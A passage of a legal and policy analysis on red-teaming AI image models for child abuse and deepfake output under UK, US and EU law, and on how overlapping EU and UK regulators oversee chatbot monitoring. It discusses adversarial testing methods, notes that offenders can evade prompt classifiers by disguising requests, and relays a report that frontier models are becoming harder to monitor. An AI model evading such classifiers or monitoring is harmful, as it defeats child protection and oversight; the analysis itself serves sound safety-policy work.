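English courts have interpreted "making" an image broadly enough to include downloading a file, so deleting a generated picture a second later does not undo the offence. Prosecutors must show that the person knew the image was, or was likely to be, an indecent image of a child. A tester who expected the model to refuse could argue that he did not know this, but he would have to do so at a criminal trial. It is also uncertain whether the defence for crime prevention covers routine product testing. The UK government told Parliament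 in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or faced significant legal risk.

American law forbids less, but this hardly helps testers. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography made without any real child, and Congress created narrower offences the following year. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material, but not material such as faked pornographic images of teenage girls. A tester cannot rely on this distinction, because she does not control whether the face in the output resembles a real child. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI images but let the charge of producing them proceed, which matters to testers because testing produces images. Britain makes no exception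 for private possession, and Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that a dismissal like this could not stand there.

The American defence to a possession charge applies to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. It would not cover a programme of thousands of tests. If a test accidentally produces illegal material, the company may also have to report its own test to NCMEC.

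The 2011 EU directive punishes only conduct "without right", so, according to its preamble, countries may provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. German law, for instance, exempts possession that serves only official or professional duties, but it is unclear whether a developer's safety test qualifies. A company with engineers in several EU countries has to check each country's law. In 2024 the Commission proposed updating the directive, partly to deal with AI. The IWF (2026) was still urging the EU to act after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

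According to Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, US law enforcement agencies can legally generate abuse images to assess a model but may lack the money or technical expertise. Reporting hotlines can legally hold such images but not generate them, and developers generally cannot legally do either.

### The British testing power

The government announced its testing defence on 12 November 2025 as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. An earlier version of the Bill covered only tests of image generators built for child abuse. The new version also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, according to a letter on the *Crime and Policing Bill* from the Home Office minister, Hanson (2025).

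Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences. A tester may investigate whether somebody built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or check whether an ordinary product could create it. The regulations may:

- attach conditions to an authorisation, and allow ministers to change, suspend or withdraw it;
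- charge testers fees that cover the government's costs;
- create an offence, punishable with a fine, for testers who break their conditions.

The Act does not name any testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The Home Office could also authorise its own staff. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that only "a small number of organisations" are expected to qualify. AISI and the Home Office are to work with outside experts to design safeguards that should stop images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect researchers' wellbeing.

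Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only creates a power to make regulations. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them, and none appears to exist as of early December. A London developer who tested an image model directly today would have no more protection than when the government announced the change. Once the regulations exist, ministers will be able to authorise individual testers without a further vote.

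British authorisation would not bind an American prosecutor, so a company based in California would have to keep the model, the images and the testing staff in Britain, or leave the work to an authorised British tester.

The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating child abuse images. It carries up to five years in prison and was not yet in force in late August. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. But a safety researcher who retrained a model to see whether its safeguards survived would be doing something similar, so it is sensible that testers can receive a defence to this offence too.

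### Testing without producing the material

Companies and child protection groups use three main indirect methods.

The first is to **check the training data**. Developers can avoid websites known to host abuse images, use hash matching to find catalogued images, and use classifiers to look for new ones. Some also consider removing adult pornography. Hash matching misses uncatalogued images, and classifiers make mistakes across billions of files. Clean data also does not guarantee a safe model, because models can combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues showed this with harmless subjects by training an image model on separate pictures of blonde people and people in glasses. The model could then generate blonde people in glasses, although its training data included no such pictures.

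Another method is to **test component abilities separately**, using lawful stand-ins for the forbidden subject. These tests show whether a model has the general skills an offender would need and whether its restrictions hold in similar cases. They can overstate the risk if the model has each skill but would refuse the real request, or understate it if the model handles every stand-in safely but would comply with the real request.

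Companies also use **classifiers that score text prompts** before an image model receives them. Testers can check such a classifier with the image model disconnected, so the test cannot produce an image. This measures only the classifier, which offenders can evade by disguising their requests, or remove if the developer has published the model's weights.

If a tester makes 3,000 attempts with stand-in requests and none succeeds, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. If offenders made 50,000 attempts a month, up to 50 could still work. A direct test of the same size would leave the same uncertainty, but a test with stand-ins also assumes that the model treats real requests the same way, and the tester cannot check this without risking a crime.

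Kale and colleagues report that some developers avoid even stand-ins. In December 2025, AISI and Thorn published a safety protocol to give companies a common baseline for training, deployment and hosting (Thorn, 2025). It lists reliable detection of abuse material in training data and outputs among the unsolved problems.

### Terrorist content and sexualised deepfakes

Criminal law restricts tests for terrorist content much less. In Britain, making or possessing a record of information likely to be useful to a terrorist carries up to 15 years in prison, so a tester who got a model to write a bomb-making manual could be prosecuted. But the statute allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which expressly includes academic research. Once the accused produces evidence of such an excuse, prosecutors must disprove it. The EU offence of provoking terrorism applies only if someone makes the message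 public, which a tester has no reason to do.

A company should still record the purpose of each test and restrict access to the results. The new testing power does not cover terrorism offences. Ministers can change the list of offences it covers, but they told Parliament they wanted to be able to do so to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images.

For sexualised deepfakes of adults, the main difference is consent. British law makes it a crime to create such an image of a real adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. A company can therefore use consenting adult volunteers to test whether its model will undress a person in an uploaded photograph. It cannot lawfully test whether the model can produce a sexualised image of a celebrity from its training data, since the celebrity has not agreed. Ministers could authorise the celebrity test because creating and requesting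 such images are both on the list of offences. US federal law and the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women focus on publishing such images, so they restrict private tests less.

Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to make, adapt, supply or offer something for use as a *nudification tool*, which creates fake intimate images of people. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider that the accused acted for that use. The accused has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool from making images without consent. Test results would be the natural evidence of such steps, so the offence gives companies a reason to test their products.

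The nudification offence is not on the list of offences for which ministers can authorise testing. A researcher who retrained an ordinary model into a nudification tool to see how easily others could do it could not rely on an authorisation unless ministers extended the list. She could still argue that a reasonable person would not see the experiment as making a tool for that use, or that she acted to prevent crime. A researcher who retrained a model to produce child abuse images for the same purpose could receive clearer protection, although the material is worse.

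### Should testers have a defence?

Child protection groups argue that a defence would let companies find weaknesses before offenders do. The IWF (2025) says the restrictions make products difficult to test because a tester could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal images. According to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025), the IWF had confirmed 426 reports of AI-related abuse material in 2025 by the time of the announcement, up from 199 in 2024. Offenders therefore already have tools that work, but the figures do not measure how many of the images came from commercial models that better testing would have fixed. AISI itself warns that tests before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people run on their own computers.

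Pfefferkorn has called on Congress to create a *safe harbor*, a rule that would protect good-faith testers from prosecution. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* reports that she wrote in the New York Times in January 2026, after the Grok scandal, that current laws fail to distinguish such testers properly from malicious users.

The main fear about a legal defence for testers is that offenders would claim to be testers after an arrest, and a jury would have to judge their motives. Britain's system avoids this by requiring authorisation before testing. An authorised tester might still keep images, let them leak or break the rules on who may see them, and the UK government's memorandum considers an offence for that reason. The images could also resemble a real victim, who would have no say in the test.

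Direct testing also adds to the amount of illegal material. If 1% of attempts succeeded, a test of 3,000 attempts would create 30 images. Ten developers testing four versions of their models a year would create about 1,200. Much of this is avoidable, because a tester who only wants to know whether a model can produce the material can stop after the first success, fix the model and start again. Software could score the images and delete them without anyone seeing them, though someone would still have to check its accuracy. The regulations should require both measures and reserve direct tests for questions that stand-ins cannot answer.

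These limits make a narrow licence easier to defend than a general safe harbor, but small developers may never receive one. An authorised charity or government laboratory could test their models for them, which would also mean that fewer organisations hold the material. Kale and colleagues likewise recommend secure testing by vetted institutions.

### Is this a direct conflict?

Content law and AI safety law are currently in tension but do not directly conflict, because a company can obey both. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, but child abuse material is not among the four risks that the Code of Practice specifies. British and EU content law requires companies to assess and reduce risks but does not prescribe a direct test. Companies can therefore meet these duties with indirect methods, although they learn less about their models than the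 duties were meant to ensure.

A direct conflict would arise if a regulator rejected indirect evidence and ordered an unauthorised company to try to produce illegal output. Ofcom has less need to do this, because its own legal defence could allow it to run the test itself. A new law is more likely to create the conflict. Section 111 only permits testing, and the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed that power but wants testing to be compulsory. If Parliament made it compulsory before ministers had authorised enough testers, a company without access to one would have to break either the testing law or the criminal law.

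## Who decides when two of these laws pull apart?

No authority has the power to rank content law, privacy law and AI law against one another. Each regulator decides what its own law requires and has some duty to consult the others when a case involves their laws. Courts can overrule any of them, usually years later.

### The regulators of one chatbot

Suppose the company has its EU base in Dublin, as OpenAI does. Six regulators then have some say over how it monitors conversations.

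| Regulator | What it decides about the chatbot | Formal links to other regulators |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, DSA team | Whether the company controls the search function's risks to society | Works with Ireland's media regulator and the board of national DSA regulators |
| European Commission, AI Office | Whether the company controls the model's risks | Attends the AI Board of member states, where the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is an observer |
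| Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) | Whether the company may use people's data as it does | Must share draft decisions with the other data protection authorities concerned |
| EDPB | Disputes between those authorities | Writes some guidelines jointly with the Commission |
| Ofcom | Whether features that the OSA covers are safe enough | Must consult the Information Commission when it drafts codes of practice |
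| UK Information Commission | Whether the company may use British users' data as it does | Must consult other regulators about its effects on growth, innovation and competition |

Cooperation is most developed among the data protection authorities. The DPC leads on a company based in Ireland, but if another country's authority raises a reasoned objection to its draft decision and the two cannot agree, the EDPB decides. In an emergency, any authority can act alone on its own territory for up to three months. A company with no EU base has to deal with each authority separately. Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, before OpenAI had a base in Ireland.

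The links between privacy and AI regulators are much weaker. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require the AI Office to consult a data protection authority before it presses a company to monitor more. In January 2026, the EDPB (2026) and the EDPS, who supervises how EU institutions use data, asked for the EDPB to become an observer at the AI Board too. Their main aim was to keep the EU's regulatory test environments consistent.

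AI safety and data protection regulators are both now in contact with AI companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a press report that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission announced that it had been engaging with several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). These subjects overlap because monitoring an agent that manages someone's email means recording some of the email's contents.

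Britain has fewer regulators to reconcile because it has no statute on frontier models. Ofcom and the data protection regulator cannot overrule each other, but in a joint statement in 2022 they promised to explain how services can comply with both regimes where safety and privacy are in tension. The Information Commission published expectations for developers of generative AI in October 2026. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, these expectations broadly match the EDPB's approach but differ on documentation and sensitive data, so a company cannot assume that a file written for the Irish regulator will satisfy the British one.

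### The duty to cooperate

The main EU rule on overlapping powers comes from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the 2023 judgment cited earlier on legitimate interests and sensitive data. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had forbidden Facebook to combine users' data with data from other websites and apps without the users' consent. It treated a GDPR breach as part of an abuse of market power, and Meta argued that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had breached the GDPR.

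The EU Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse. But the EU treaties impose a *duty of sincere cooperation*, which means in practice:

1. The authority must check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already decided on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that decision, although it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
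2. If it is unsure what the decision covers, or a data protection authority is examining the same conduct, it must consult that authority and, if necessary, wait.
3. If nobody is investigating but it believes that the conduct breaches the GDPR, it must still consult.
4. The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time. If it does not reply, or does not object, the competition authority may continue.

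Suppose the DPC orders an AI company to delete all conversations after 30 days, and the AI Office later finds that the company is missing attacks that develop over months. If the ruling applies by analogy, the AI Office could not decide for itself that the GDPR allows the company to keep conversations for a year and order it to do so. But it could find the remaining safeguards inadequate and require others, such as stricter limits on what the model will do. The DPC would in effect decide how much data the company may use, and the AI Office would decide whether the model is safe enough with that much data. The company might have to withdraw a feature to satisfy both.

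The analogy is imperfect because the Bundeskartellamt applied the GDPR itself, whereas the AI Office could press for more monitoring under the AI Act without ever mentioning the GDPR. On content law, the EDPB interprets the duty broadly in its guidelines on the DSA. It expects the Commission, national DSA regulators and data protection authorities to consult one another whenever they examine conduct that another of them supervises. The EDPB reports that the public authorities that responded to its consultation on the guidelines wanted legal certainty and no conflicting enforcement. No equivalent guidance exists for the AI Act.

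Regulators also need to be able to share information. In July 2026 the EDPB (2026) asked the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators with different responsibilities to exchange information, including confidential information. Without one, the AI Office might know from a company's confidential file how long the company stores conversations but be unsure whether it may tell the DPC.

If the regulators still disagree, the company has to challenge the DPC in the Irish courts, which could refer questions to the Court of Justice, and the Commission in the EU's General Court. This is slow. The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, which concerns press publishers' rights, had got only as far as an adviser's opinion in November 2026, according to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*.

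### Fines for the same conduct

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence (*ne bis in idem*). The rule applies to administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal penalties. A Belgian case shows that it protects companies less than its name suggests.

In *bpost* (2022), Belgium's postal regulator had fined the national postal company €2.3 million over its discounts, and the competition authority had fined it €37.4 million over the same discounts. After a court annulled the first fine, bpost argued that the second was a second prosecution. The Court of Justice held that the rule protects a company only if an earlier decision is final and concerns identical facts. Even then, two authorities may both act if:

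- the two laws pursue different, complementary aims;
- clear rules allow the company to foresee both proceedings;
- the authorities coordinate and act close together in time;
- the total penalty is no heavier than the seriousness of the conduct warrants.

Suppose a thief uses one unpatched server to copy a model's weights and thousands of users' chats. The AI Office could fine the company for failing to protect the model, and the DPC could fine it for failing to protect the chats. The company would argue that both fines punish the same failure. The regulators could reply that the model and the chats are separate losses, and that the two laws have different aims. They would probably win if they had coordinated, but the company's argument would be much stronger if they had never spoken to each other, so the duty to cooperate is also in the regulators' interest.

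Parallel cases already exist. The Commission opened its investigation into Grok on X in January 2026, and the DPC opened its own the following month, partly about the same sexualised images.

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fines under the DSA, the GDPR and the AI Act's rules for models add up to 13% of turnover, or $2.6 billion. Britain's two laws could add up to another 14%, or $2.8 billion, though the OSA's limit counts only revenue from the regulated service. The Commission can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, here about $2.7 million a day, to make a company comply with the DSA. Actual fines are usually far below these limits, and regulators are unlikely to all impose their maximums.

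The GDPR caps the total fine when linked uses of data breach several of its provisions, but no EU law caps the combined fines under different laws. When national authorities set fines under the AI Act, they must take into account fines that other authorities have imposed for the same conduct. The article on fines for general-purpose models does not include this requirement, so a company fined under it would have to rely on the general principle of proportionality. The EDPB adopted guidelines in September on how fines relate to data protection authorities' other powers, but they cover only the GDPR.

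### Joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act

The EDPB and the Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, but the schedule has slipped repeatedly. In November 2025 the EDPS expected them in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026 an EU official promised a draft "in the coming months" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). Neither body appears to have published a draft by early December.

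*A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) lists the topics that an EDPB lawyer described at a conference in June: transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. The guidelines may let companies use one document for both the GDPR's impact assessment and the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment. This would help businesses that use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Monitoring by providers of general-purpose models is not on the list, although the guidelines could address it under risk assessments.

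Companies will have to wait for final guidelines on the AI Act even after a draft appears. The EDPB and the Commission published similar draft guidelines on the Digital Markets Act in October 2025 and received more than 100 submissions, which the European Commission (2025) published five months later. At that pace, the final AI Act guidelines are unlikely before the second half of 2027. They could explain how to balance interests when scanning conversations, but they cannot create a legal basis that the law does not contain.

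### The two omnibus laws

The Commission proposed two packages of amendments in November 2025, both known as the Digital Omnibus. The one on AI is now law, but the one that would change the GDPR is still under negotiation.

#### The AI omnibus

Regulation 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication (Cooley, 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, added new bans and strengthened the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also extended the permission to use sensitive data for correcting bias beyond high-risk systems. The EDPB and the EDPS had wanted to limit this use to cases where bias could do serious harm, but the final text permits it only where "strictly necessary".

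This permission still does not cover monitoring for misuse, so a company may have a clearer right to examine users' ethnic origin to check its model for bias than to process their health data while looking for biological weapons.

#### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The Commission proposed a new article, then numbered 88c, confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. In April the member states rejected it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 October, however, they had included it in their negotiating position as Article 88bis. The European Parliament will probably adopt its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Parliament, the member states and the Commission then have to agree on a text, so Article 88bis is unlikely to become law before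 mid-2027.

Checking conversations for misuse could count as operating an AI system, so Article 88bis might give safety classifiers a firmer legal basis. But it would apply equally to a company that mined old chats to build a shopping assistant. It would not limit how long a company may keep a flagged conversation or who may read it.

According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states also softened or dropped other parts of the proposal. They rejected a narrower definition of personal data, which might have taken some chats stored without names outside the GDPR. They prefer national reporting portals to a single EU one, and they want additional safeguards before companies train models on sensitive data.

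The Commission's original exception for sensitive data would cover only small amounts left in an AI system by accident. Companies would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. This would suit training data better than safety monitoring, because a classifier for biological weapons cannot avoid processing information about illness and may need to keep some of it.

#### Who wants what

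The EDPB accepts that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interests but wants safeguards. Together with the EDPS, it opposed the narrower definition of personal data. According to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the two bodies support the longer deadline for reporting data breaches and want a clearer exception for leftover sensitive data.

Businesses complained that the member states were cutting too much from the Commission's proposal. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, said in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in completely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (June 2026), a law-and-economics critique, objects that the member states were moving rules from the articles into the recitals, which leaves more to the regulators'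 interpretation. The restored AI article addresses some of this criticism, but regulators would still decide how to weigh the interests.

Digital rights groups want fewer changes or none. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the member states' early cuts but argued that rejecting the whole package would be safest. After the October vote, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems called the new article a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). noyb argues that the article would automatically make almost any use of data for AI lawful, and that the safeguards it mentions, such as the right to object, already apply.

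noyb may be overstating the effect of the article. Article 88bis refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interests, which includes the balancing test, so a court could well decide that companies must still weigh users' rights. In that case, the article would mostly confirm what regulators already accept. noyb is right, though, that the article adds little protection, and users whose conversations a company scans would need more of it.

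### Four possible remedies

#### A statutory legal basis for safety monitoring

A specific provision in the AI Act would supply the missing permission described in earlier sections. It could allow providers of models with systemic risk to scan for the four dangers that the Code of Practice specifies, store only flagged exchanges and process any sensitive data in them. The exception that lets messaging companies scan for child abuse is a useful template, because it has an end date and requires companies to publish their error rates.

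Legislators should permit this rather than require it. A duty to scan everything could breach the DSA's ban on general monitoring and would take away users' right to object. With specific safeguards, the provision could cover sensitive data under the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest.

The burden falls on everyone whose conversations companies scan, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The list of dangers companies scan for would also tend to grow, since a system built to detect questions about weapons can easily be used to detect talk of drugs or political extremism. The Court of Justice could still strike down the provision if it allowed general and indiscriminate monitoring.

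#### A fixed maximum retention period

A legal limit on how long companies can store chats would replace each company's own judgement with a number that users could check. It would also stop companies from citing vague safety reasons for keeping chats for years. However, no single limit suits every kind of misuse.

In the earlier example, an attacker's account makes 12 suspicious requests, each three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. If the requests are spread evenly over six months, a company that keeps conversations for 30 days sees only two at a time, which raises the chance that the account belongs to an attacker from 1 in a million to 9 in a million. With 90 days it sees six, and the chance is about 0.07%. Keeping all six months raises the chance to 35%, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a month would then hold 600 million at any time, instead of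 the 100 million it would hold with 30 days.

A two-part limit would reduce this problem. The law could require companies to delete the text of unflagged conversations after 30 days but let them keep a count of suspicious requests per account for six months. As with the safety scores Anthropic keeps for seven years, though, a wrong count would be hard to dispute once the text was deleted. A limit alone also wouldn't help a company that lacks permission to scan.

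#### Joint supervision

The AI Office and the lead data protection authority could examine a company's monitoring system together. This would prevent contradictory orders and make it easier to justify two fines for the same conduct. It would also make it harder for a company to tell each regulator that the other requires its current design.

A joint body could not simply take over the decisions, because the Charter requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes laws and promotes Europe's AI industry. Money is another obstacle, as the EDPB says that a considerable rise in complaints, partly due to AI, is already straining data protection authorities' resources.

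Joint advice before launch would take fewer resources and may not need a new law. Companies must already consult a data protection authority about high-risk scanning, and the authority has eight weeks to advise and can take six more. The AI Office could contribute to that advice. The main drawback is delay. A company could wait up to 14 weeks to deploy a classifier, while the model it is meant to protect is either already in use without it or held back.

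#### A protected route for disclosure to regulators

Companies have reasons to tell regulators as little as possible. A frank incident report to the AI Office could show that a company kept chats too long, and the DPC could then fine it. A protected reporting route would let a company disclose incidents, trigger rules and monitoring failures in confidence, and would limit how regulators could use that information against it.

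German law bars authorities from using a company's own notice of a data breach in proceedings to fine that company unless it agrees. An EU rule could extend this protection to incident reports under the AI Act.

A company could confess to escape punishment, so the protection should cover the report itself but not evidence that investigators find independently, and it should not apply to deliberate breaches. Users would also know less than regulators about what happened to their data unless the company still had to notify them. The protection has to fit the EDPB's request for wider information sharing, because companies will disclose less to the AI Office if everything they say can reach an authority that may fine them for it. One solution would be to let regulators share such reports but use them only to fix the problem.
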